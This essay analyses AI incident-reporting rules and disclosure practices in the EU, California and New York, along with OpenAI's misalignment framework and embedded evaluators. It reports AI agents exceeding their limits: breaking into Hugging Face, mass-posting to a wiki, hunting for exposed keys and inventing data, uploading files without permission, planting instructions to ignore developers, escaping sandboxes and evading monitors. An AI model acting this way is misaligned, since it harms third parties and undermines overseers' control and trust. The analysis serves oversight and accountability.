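| EU AI Act, Article 73 (applies since August 2026) | A high-risk AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some providers | Not covered |
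| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (applies since August 2025) | Similar harms involving the most capable general-purpose models, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious breach counts without further harm, but other near misses don't |
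| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights, or from loss of control of the model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | California Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Only the deception category |
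| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect in January 2027) | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | As in California |

Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents, took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that came into force a week earlier, did not postpone Article 73, but it postponed most of the other rules for high-risk systems, including the ones that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. Until then, a lawyer could argue that no system is legally high-risk, even though the duty to report is already in force.

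Even after those dates, the Act will generally apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. The omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will usually report to the AI Office, which passes the information to a national authority.

The official guidance is late too. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) did not appear until that September. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one.

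The voluntary code of practice explains how to meet a mandatory duty. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This should make companies a little more willing to report doubtful cases.

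The theft category in California's definition covers the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. It wouldn't apply if the police recovered the weights before anyone was hurt. Under the EU code, the same theft would be a cybersecurity breach with a five-day reporting deadline.

New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 with a broader rule that also covered critical failures of technical or administrative controls, if they gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. A developer might have had to report a failed safeguard even if another safeguard had prevented the harm. The final version adopts California's definition instead.

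An incident reported to a regulator may still stay out of public view. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, and its emergency office will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. Reports under the EU code also go to authorities instead of the public. Outside researchers studying safeguards may therefore learn little even about incidents that companies report.

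### How a safeguard can remove an event from the record

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant counts as a high-risk system and drafts a prescription for ten times the right dose. If the patient takes the drug and dies, the assistant's provider has ten days to report it under Article 73. The provider has nothing to report under that article if the hospital's dose-checking software rejects the order, a pharmacist across town notices the mistake, or the order arrives at an empty bed. The official record therefore omits these cases, whether a safeguard, an outsider's caution or luck prevented the harm.

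Recording only the harmful attempts that get through makes the record misleading about safeguards. Suppose one developer's agents attempt something seriously harmful 1,000 times a year, and its safeguards stop 99% of the attempts. Another developer's agents make only 20 attempts, but its safeguards stop just half. Each developer reports ten incidents, so a regulator can't tell that the first has much stronger safeguards and agents that attempt harm far more often. If the first developer's safeguards slip from 99% to 98%, its reports double to 20, but the regulator can't tell whether the safeguards got worse or the agents made twice as many attempts.

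Nobody could calculate the 99% from such a record. To find how often a safeguard works, a researcher needs its successes as well as its failures, but a harm-based rule includes only events in which the safeguards failed to stop serious harm.

The same gap exists for attacks on AI systems. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that harm triggers Article 73, but compromise alone does not. They include EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that Microsoft fixed after researchers reported it, among the flaws that fall outside the article unless they cause such harm.

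The 2026 incidents show how unclear the boundary is. The student and the maintainer stopped the malicious code from AISI's test, which probably kept that event below every threshold in the table.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. One reason for doubt is that the Act doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI was running tests that included an unreleased model. In November, the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

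In another episode, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concludes that this fits neither the security breach nor the serious harm category in the code. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, also places it below the AI Act's threshold. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it. No safeguard gets credit for the lack of serious harm here, but the effect on the official record is the same because no rule clearly required a report of the agents' large-scale misbehavior.

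Companies can report more than the law demands. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes one case, and OpenAI has since promised its own standards for disclosing misbehaviour. But if only some companies report voluntarily, they will look worse in the official record than those that don't.

### What data-protection law does differently

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also excuses companies from some notifications when their safeguards work, but it loses less information. It has three levels:

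1. The company must document every breach of personal data, including its effects and what the company did about it, so that the authority can check.
2. It must notify the data-protection authority, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.
3. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. It can skip this step if encryption or a similar measure made the data unreadable, or if it has since acted to remove the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead.

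The GDPR bases notification on risk rather than observed harm, so it separates safeguards from luck better than Article 73 does. If a thief steals a laptop full of well-encrypted medical records, the company may not have to notify anyone. If the records are unencrypted, it has to notify the authority and probably the patients, even if the thief later wipes the disk without looking, because the company can't count on that when it assesses the risk.

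Losing personal data counts as a breach, just as leaking it does, so the rules would apply to the database case. If the backup had restored all 2,000 records within the hour, the company could probably have decided not to notify the authority. It would still have had to write down what happened, including that the backup worked.

The AI Act has no equivalent register of contained incidents. It will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which companies must retain for at least six months. But nobody has to review the logs and note which safeguards prevented harm. Pustozerova and colleagues add that six months may be too short to catch an attacker who compromises an agent gradually.

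The GDPR's approach has weaknesses too. The company assesses the risk first and has an interest in finding it low. The internal record helps only if the authority asks to see it. The authority may also soon receive fewer notifications, because the Commission has proposed requiring them only for high-risk breaches. That proposal, which would also extend the deadline to 96 hours, is in a separate omnibus that was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

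### Should near misses be reportable?

The most practical argument for limiting reports to actual harm is workload. In the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, under 1% of reported safety incidents did major harm. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, a regulator that asked for all of them would receive more than 100 times as many reports as one that asked only for those that did major harm. *Article 73* requires the authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of each notification. That would be impossible if most notifications concerned errors that a filter had caught.

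Companies also need to know when they have broken the law. A death is usually easy to identify, but whether an event was a near miss depends on what might have happened, and reasonable people disagree about that. AISI's incident could score 21 or 500 on the same aviation scale, depending on how a reviewer judged the remaining safeguards. A company shouldn't be fined for choosing the lower of two defensible scores.

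Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately cause an incident at a competitor to force it to disclose secrets in its report. The more kinds of event a company must report, the easier this becomes. They also note that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting.

A harm-only rule, however, fits poorly with the Commission's aims for Article 73. The draft guidance lists an "early warning system" as the article's first purpose, meant to help authorities identify dangerous patterns early. A regulator that hears only about serious harm gets its first warning after someone has been hurt. Sidhu and colleagues also describe harms that look trivial individually but are severe in total, such as a small bias in a widely used recruitment tool. Each rejected applicant's case, taken alone, might not qualify as serious.

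Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI, and cite CSET researchers who want companies to report incidents and near misses of any severity. European aviation combines mandatory reporting with protection for the people who report.

The arguments for collecting data on near misses seem stronger than those against, but they don't seem to justify treating near misses like deaths. The added workload is mainly a reason not to require an urgent report for each one. Companies could instead submit counts every few months, much as oil refineries count demands on their safety systems. Regulators could then ask for details when a count looks unusual.

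Legal certainty is also less of a problem if the trigger is an observable event rather than a judgement about what might have followed. It is nearly as easy to check whether an agent gained access to an outside system without permission, or whether staff used the emergency shutdown, as whether someone died. The EU code already has such a trigger for cybersecurity breaches, although companies can still argue about which breaches are "serious". California's deception category is less clear, because the developer must decide whether the model's behaviour "materially" increased a catastrophic risk.

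Event-based triggers would still overlook some near misses, including the prescription that arrives at an empty bed. The hospital might never learn of that error, in which case it could not report it under any rule.

### What reporting templates ask about safeguards

Even when a company files a report, the form may have no question about what limited the damage. Sidhu and colleagues compare templates from the European Commission, the OECD and CSET. The Commission's includes questions such as "What went wrong with the system?" and leaves the definitive cause for a later report. The OECD's has more detailed categories, including human error, deliberate misuse and excessive reliance on the system. These questions and categories cover only the causes of harm.

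CSET's proposed template comes a little closer because it includes a question about whether the harm can be remedied. For the database case, a reporter could answer that most of the deletions were reversible. But this describes the harm without mentioning the backup that made it reversible, and a company that recovered the records by luck could give the same answer. CSET also recommends an independent agency to investigate facts that aren't apparent when the report is filed. Such an agency could check a company's claims about its own safeguards.

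The EU code of practice has a similar bias. Its list of what a serious-incident report should contain includes any failure or circumvention of safety measures that contributed to the harm, but has no item for measures that worked. The list mentions near-miss data only as part of a pattern connected to a serious incident that the company is already reporting.

Sidhu and colleagues propose their own template, with one field for safeguards, where the reporter describes "any known limitations, safeguards, or mitigations relevant to the incident". The field is optional free text and doesn't prompt the reporter to say whether each safeguard was on, whether it worked or when it acted. If a company wrote "output filter and human review", a reader wouldn't know whether these had stopped the incident or missed it completely.

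The dates on the form are more useful. The form requires the incident's start, detection and end, and the reporter can mark each as known, estimated or unknown. A reader could calculate from the first two that the alarm in the database case took four minutes. But the end date is when the system returned to normal, not when the harm stopped. If the company cut off the agent immediately but spent two days repairing the permission check, the form would show a two-day incident with no sign of the fast response.

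A few structured questions would fix most of this. For each safeguard, the reporter could choose from short lists, and use the template's existing labels for uncertainty. The database case would look like this:

| Safeguard | Planned? | On? | Tested by the event? | Result | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Failed | Known |
| Bulk-deletion alarm and on-call engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stopped the agent after four minutes | Known |
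| Previous evening's backup | Yes | Yes | Yes | Restored 1,900 of 2,000 records | Known |

Short lists would also fit Pustozerova and colleagues' advice to prefer broad categories over narrative text, which can reveal private information. The "planned" column would separate a company's own safeguards from cases like the one in which a student caught AISI's agent.

An estimate of prevented harm should probably stay optional, especially in a first report. If the form includes one, it should require the company to state the baseline for the estimate next to it, since most companies would otherwise presumably pick the most flattering comparison.

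## What AI laboratories disclose and who checks it

The law requires few reports of contained incidents, so outsiders depend mostly on what AI companies choose to publish. In early September 2026 OpenAI admitted in a post that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing cases of misalignment (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*). On 16 September OpenAI published voluntary rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six cases.

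### How OpenAI decides what to publish

OpenAI's framework covers misalignment, in which an AI system's goals or actions diverge from human intentions and values (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). A case can qualify without any harm, so the framework can include near misses that the EU's rules omit. A break-in by human hackers would presumably fall outside it, regardless of how well OpenAI's safeguards performed.

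Fried and Sabin (2026) describe OpenAI's disclosure procedure in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is "ready for disclosure" and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer, and OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes one. Security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details.

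The slowest track is mainly for complex cases that involve third parties. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would therefore get the loosest timetable, even though outsiders would have the strongest interest in knowing whether OpenAI had contained it. Some delay is reasonable, because publishing a flaw before its owner has fixed it invites more attacks. But OpenAI could at least publish a short first notice saying whether the activity has stopped.

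If reviewers overrule an employee who wants to publish a case, the employee can appeal to senior leadership, so the decision stays inside the company. OpenAI says it favours transparency when a case's significance is uncertain. It also wants to work with other developers and regulators on more objective criteria, which suggests that the current criteria leave a lot to judgement.

The three tracks depend on how much investigation a case needs. Fried and Sabin describe no requirement that a report name the safeguards that were on, say which worked and which failed, or estimate the harm they prevented.

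### Safeguards in the published cases

In one of the first six cases, a model that needed earnings data searched public GitHub repositories for exposed access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and made up the figures when it couldn't get the real ones. The data provider's login checks may have stopped it, or the exposed keys may, by luck, not have opened the right service. Fried and Sabin's summary fits either explanation, and neither would be a reason to credit OpenAI's own safeguards.

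In another case, models uploaded data and an image from a task to public file-hosting sites without asking the user, once in October and once in January. The remaining harm depends on whether anyone downloaded the files and how long they stayed online, but Fried and Sabin report neither. OpenAI may also have been slow to detect the uploads. It describes all six cases as behaviour it observed in the six months before publication. If it first noticed the October upload during that period, it did so at least four months after the upload.

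In a third case, an unreleased model inserted instructions into its summaries of its own earlier work, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. The count shows how far the problem spread, but to judge containment, readers would also need to know whether the model later obeyed the instructions.

OpenAI's longer account of its largest case, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is much better on all three points. It dates the alert, describes the shutdown and reports that agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face but that OpenAI's own customer data was unaffected. When OpenAI rebuilt its package server in early July, it erased the agents' message board. OpenAI could easily have presented this as a success, but it calls the erasure a "side effect" because the leaders handling the response did not know about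 the board.

Even a detailed report can leave out the standard that a model violated. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, a post by a specialist in verification and validation (checking that a system meets its requirements), criticises OpenAI's report on the model that published results on GitHub after staff told it to use only Slack. The report never mentions that OpenAI already had a relevant rule in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The specialist calls this omission a classic warning sign of a process failure. The omission also makes credit harder to assign, because readers can't tell which test or safeguard should have enforced the rule.

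### Why tens of thousands of episodes are not tens of thousands of incidents

OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Three weeks earlier, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had bypassed guardrails, escaped sandboxes, hijacked websites or tried to avoid monitors, among other things. Mills's unnamed sources thought the total could grow much larger.

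The two numbers count different things, so the gap between them is not evidence that OpenAI was hiding more than 99% of its incidents.

- **An alert** is a monitor's judgement that something may be wrong. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, explains that a flag means an agent's actions need review. It doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed anyone.
- **An episode**, in Mills's article, is an occasion when a model took a step that outside evaluators would consider problematic.
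- **An incident**, as defined earlier, caused harm or came close to causing it.

Suppose the company in the database case gives its agent a decoy copy of the customer records, and the agent tries to delete them all. That is an episode but not an incident, because no real customer could have lost anything. If the agent tries to delete the live records and the permission check stops it, the episode is also a near miss. One incident can also include many episodes, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

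Mills's total includes some cases from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke a model into misbehaving. It counts both successful and failed attempts, and most of the cases are not known to have caused real-world harm. The companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehavior produces a large total. For example, misbehavior in 5% of 400,000 runs would produce 20,000 episodes.

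The same was true of alerts at OpenAI earlier in the year. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents*, a news article, reports that about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many because of OpenAI's own red-teaming, and that none set off an alert at the highest level.

The backlog still matters because it includes the successes that case reports and legal filings leave out. A company could publish how many attempts each safeguard faced and how many it stopped, without writing thousands of postmortems. It would have to count red-teaming separately from ordinary use, because a filter that stops 95% of staged attacks might stop a larger or smaller share of real ones.

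### What other laboratories publish

Anthropic reports much of this material in system cards, the documents it releases with its models. According to Mills, the card for Opus 5.5 reports that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of one test. Anthropic stressed that the test was adversarial and that the model could not solve the task without escaping. A rate of attempts is more informative than a single story, but to credit the sandbox, a reader would also need to know how often it stopped those attempts.

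The two companies' approaches have different gaps. OpenAI's framework produces separate reports with target dates, but a handful of cases can't show how common the behaviour is. System cards can give rates and examples together, but a company that relied on them alone would not publish an incident until its next model was ready.

There is much less to compare for Google DeepMind and Meta. METR compiled its list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by using an AI agent to search public documents. It included every individual incident that a company had described in enough detail, except those from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The search found 21 incidents in Anthropic's system cards, three in an OpenAI blog post, and none from Google DeepMind or Meta. Companies that took part in a METR assessment in February and March 2026 shared two more anonymously.

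The list predates OpenAI's framework, so OpenAI's share would be larger now. The list is also poor evidence that Google DeepMind and Meta had fewer incidents. METR warns that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch, and that many public descriptions contain too little detail to grade with confidence.

### A dispute over containment at Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up whose founders had worked for the US government's DOGE cost-cutting team, gained access to Anthropic's business systems under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Its AI agents found a way in within 12 hours. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Washington Post, the agents used weaknesses in commercial software that Anthropic had bought for administration and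 sales. They reached meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models.

Both sides agree that the agents got in. Anthropic's case for its safeguards has four parts:

- Cathedral tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed, before turning to the outside products.
- Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.
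- Anthropic cut off access the same day, and disabled the commercial software until the supplier had confirmed a fix.
- The agents did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of Anthropic's AI systems or its model weights.

Cathedral's draft report described a severe mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around America's most vulnerable technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the programme's rules and not disclosed everything it had done. Cathedral said it had followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible.

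Much of the disagreement is about baselines, since Anthropic compares the intrusion with one that reached its models and Cathedral compares it with no intrusion. Each also has a commercial interest, because Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's monitoring led it to cut off the access. "Some" activity could mean the first login or the last download. AiSeek's English summary, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), is as ambiguous about timing as the Chinese report. Anthropic shut off the access "that day", which could mean the day of the alarm or the day Cathedral got in touch. If Anthropic acted only after hearing from Cathedral, the intrusion was contained because the intruders disclosed it, which Anthropic can't expect a criminal to do.

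The model weights, too, may have gone untouched either because a barrier stopped the agents or because Cathedral chose not to try. By Cathedral's own account it was holding back, so the weights' safety is only weak evidence that the barriers around them worked. The failed attempts on Anthropic's own software are better evidence because they were a real test, but so far only Anthropic has vouched for them.

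Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Washington Post's request. He concluded that Cathedral had found a serious problem and that Anthropic had fallen short in managing its outside suppliers, though he considers managing them difficult for everyone. His view is about whether the safeguards were adequate, and it can be right even if everything Anthropic says about containment is true. To check what Anthropic says about containment, an independent reviewer would need the times of the first login, the first alarm and the cut-off, and a record of what the agents tried.

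### Evaluators inside the companies

Since the autumn of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the reasons. Outsiders used to test mainly finished models shortly before release, and Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. Testing the model alone also cannot show whether a company's monitors cover every use of it or how staff respond to an alarm, and many risks depend on such procedures.

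Anthropic gave six METR employees "employee-like access" in October, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). They have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require some redactions. Other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

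The redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose these removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they have to rely on METR's judgment of what the evidence implies, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

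**OpenAI** announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can ask the organisations to redact confidential information and delay publication. The agreements' other terms differ.

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It is studying whether models try to undermine the measures that align or control them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.
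- **METR** is examining misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which include access to transcripts from the run and to records from the monitors. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a separate assessment of the monitors.
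- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, but that Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment from OpenAI.
- **Goodfire**, which studies what happens inside models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

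Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these arrangements, that it expects to deepen them, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

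### Could they check a claim that a safeguard worked?

METR comes closest to checking claims about monitors in its work at OpenAI, where it can compare the monitors' records with what the agents did. Without the transcripts that a monitor didn't flag, nobody can tell how much it missed. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.4 monitor had flagged every interaction that staff had independently reported, along with others. That is encouraging, but this comparison could reveal only misses that an employee happened to notice.

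Suppose a monitor flags 90 serious episodes and leaves 100,000 transcripts unflagged. An evaluator reads 1,000 of the unflagged ones, chosen at random, and finds two more serious episodes. That suggests the monitor missed about 200 overall, so it caught 90 of 290, or 31%. Because the evaluator found only two, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 79%. Even 79% would contradict a company's claim to have caught nearly everything. Evaluators can narrow the range by reading more transcripts or by searching where misbehaviour is most likely.

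Transluce could find that OpenAI's tests overlook some kinds of deception, which is indirectly relevant to safeguards. But its agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the one that drove most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found a serious weakness in a similar model, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full findings, but the public wouldn't see them.

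Claims about the human response are harder to check than claims about software. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that an alarm went off and a manager decided to let the run continue. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These rules give OpenAI some reason to cooperate and protect it against rumours. But independent proof of such a decision would often be in Slack, which Apollo can't read.

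None of OpenAI's four agreements, as the parties describe them, is for investigating a particular incident from the first alarm to the shutdown. OpenAI did commission an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but Fortune reports that OpenAI chose the dates it covered. Those dates excluded both the ignored alarm of 27 June and the slow response on 19 July. METR's wider access at Anthropic may be better suited to this kind of investigation, although its published work there has mostly assessed risks rather than reconstructed incidents.

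## How pass-or-fail verdicts affect reporting

The team whose system misbehaved is often the first to know about an incident, and it may expect to do badly in a review. If the review can only end in "pass" or "fail", a team that contained an incident well gets the same verdict as one that didn't, and both have a reason not to report it.

### The decision to report

Suppose a team knows about an incident and cares only about what happens to itself, such as losing a bonus or being embarrassed in front of colleagues. It reports if

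cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost of being found out

Suppose a "failure" verdict carries a penalty of 10 units. If the team hides the incident, there is a 20% chance that somebody discovers it, and the team then gets the 10-unit penalty for the failure and another 20 for hiding it. The average penalty for hiding is 0.2 × 30 = 6 units, which is less than 10, so the team hides the incident.

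If the organisation instead gives contained incidents a milder verdict with a penalty of 3, the expected penalty for hiding one is 0.2 × 23 = 4.6, so the team reports. But the organisation could also keep the pass-or-fail verdict and punish hiding more severely. Once the extra sanction for hiding exceeds 40, the expected penalty for hiding exceeds 0.2 × 50 = 10, and the team is again better off reporting. Better detection has the same effect.

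| Verdict | Cost of reporting | Extra sanction for hiding | Chance of discovery | Average cost of hiding | The team's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 10 | 20 | 20% | 6 | Hide |
| Contained | 3 | 20 | 20% | 4.6 | Report |
| Failure | 10 | 45 | 20% | 11 | Report |
| Failure | 10 | 20 | 40% | 12 | Report |
| Contained | 3 | 20 | 5% | 1.15 | Hide |

The last row matters because good containment makes discovery less likely. If a backup restores every record overnight, no customer will complain. With a 5% chance of discovery, even the milder verdict deters reporting, and the team reports only if the penalty is about 1 or less. The best-contained incidents may therefore go unreported unless the penalty is almost zero.

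Heavier sanctions for hiding incidents can also discourage teams from reporting or finding them. A team that stays silent for a week and then regrets it faces the extra sanction if it confesses, so it may never confess. If the sanction applies only to incidents the team knew about, the team has a reason not to look for incidents.

The model also treats the team as a single person, but an engineer might lose a promotion by reporting an incident, while the employer would pay the fine for hiding it. Other people report because they think it is right, or fail to report because it never occurs to them that anyone would want to know.

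### Evidence from hospitals and building sites

The best-known studies of under-reporting examine pressures related to pass-or-fail verdicts, such as punitive managers and bonuses for low injury counts. They test the model only indirectly, because they don't compare pass-or-fail verdicts with graded ones.

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected well-led hospital units to have fewer drug errors. Her study covered eight randomly selected units in two teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators read patients' charts, visited the units daily and collected confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, counting errors that hurt patients and those that could have. Separately, 159 staff returned a survey about their unit and its nurse manager.

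The units with better-rated managers had more detected errors. The correlation between a unit's error rate and its manager's coaching rating was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings of the units matched exactly. Edmondson concluded that the error rates reflected both how many mistakes staff made and how willing they were to report them. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. That ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

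The way investigators learned of each error also fits this explanation. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors they knew about only from voluntary reports, but only 0.31 for errors that also turned up in the charts, which depend less on people's willingness to admit mistakes. Drug harm that involved no mistake was unrelated to the ratings, which counts against the idea that the well-led units simply had sicker patients.

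But with only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance. The survey's direct measure of willingness to report correlated with the error rate at 0.55, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson acknowledges that her data can't separate the errors staff made from the errors investigators detected. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since staff who already talk freely about mistakes may give their managers higher ratings.

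Edmondson adds in Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* that these differences appear between wards of the same hospital and depend on particular doctors and nurse managers. If AI companies are similar, a company-wide promise of blameless postmortems won't help a team much when its manager punishes people for reporting bad news.

Studies of building sites provide evidence about reporting by employers as well as by staff. Psychologist Tahira Probst's laboratory at Washington State University distinguishes two stages at which an injury can drop out of the statistics. The worker may not tell the employer, or the employer may not tell the regulator. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) studied the second stage among 2,400 construction workers at a large semiconductor factory. Their study compared the injury logs that companies must keep by law with the injuries reported to the site's insurance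 programme, according to *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013).

Companies with a poor safety climate, meaning roughly that workers thought managers didn't take safety seriously, failed to record 81% of eligible injuries. Companies with a positive climate failed to record 47%, according to a summary in *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*. If each group had 100 eligible injuries, the companies with the poor climate would record 19 and those with the positive climate 53, so the companies with the poor climate would look almost three times as safe.

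This study has an advantage over Edmondson's because the insurance records provide a separate count of injuries. It is still weak evidence about fear, since managers who neglect safety may also neglect paperwork. Even the companies with a good climate left out nearly half of their injuries, so a better climate doesn't solve the whole problem. The insurance records also miss injuries that workers told nobody about.

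Moore and colleagues asked workers directly about those. Of the 135 plumbers and pipe workers who returned their survey, 36 had failed to report an injury at some point. These 36 could choose several reasons:

- 72% said that the injury was small.
- 47% accepted pain as a natural part of the job.
- 25% feared that contractors wouldn't hire them again.
- 14% wanted to keep a safety bonus.
- 8% expected management to retaliate.

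Only 22% of the people who received the survey replied, so the percentages are rough. But the most common reason for not reporting an injury was that it didn't seem worth reporting. Some of these workers may have decided the injury was small because reporting it would have caused them trouble. Others probably needed a clearer rule about what to report, and a milder verdict wouldn't have changed their minds.

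Punishment does seem to discourage reporting on some sites. EHS Today describes a survey by Lipscomb and colleagues in which reporting was 50% less prevalent among union carpenters whose employers disciplined workers for injuries. This is closer to the model, because the penalty follows from the injury itself. But sites that discipline injured workers probably differ from other sites in many ways. A systematic review, *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, finds that under-reporting is common but that estimates of its extent depend on how researchers measure it. It calls for studies that follow workers over time, which would help show whether a change in policy comes before a change in reporting.

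### Bonuses and zero targets

A bonus for having no injuries is close to a pass-or-fail verdict on a whole team, since one report can cost everyone the money. BP's refinery in Texas City tied bonuses to low injury rates before an explosion killed 15 workers there in 2005. According to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, an independent panel later found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions. The panel's finding doesn't show that the bonuses caused the fear or the explosion.

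GAO reviewed 26 studies, only two of which had tested whether incentive programmes affect injury reporting. Neither found an effect. One examined rewards for safe behaviour, such as suggesting improvements, which give workers no obvious reason to hide an injury. The other examined bonuses for low injury rates, but it relied on nurses' impressions of how often people in their workplaces reported injuries. GAO calls its results "not definitive".

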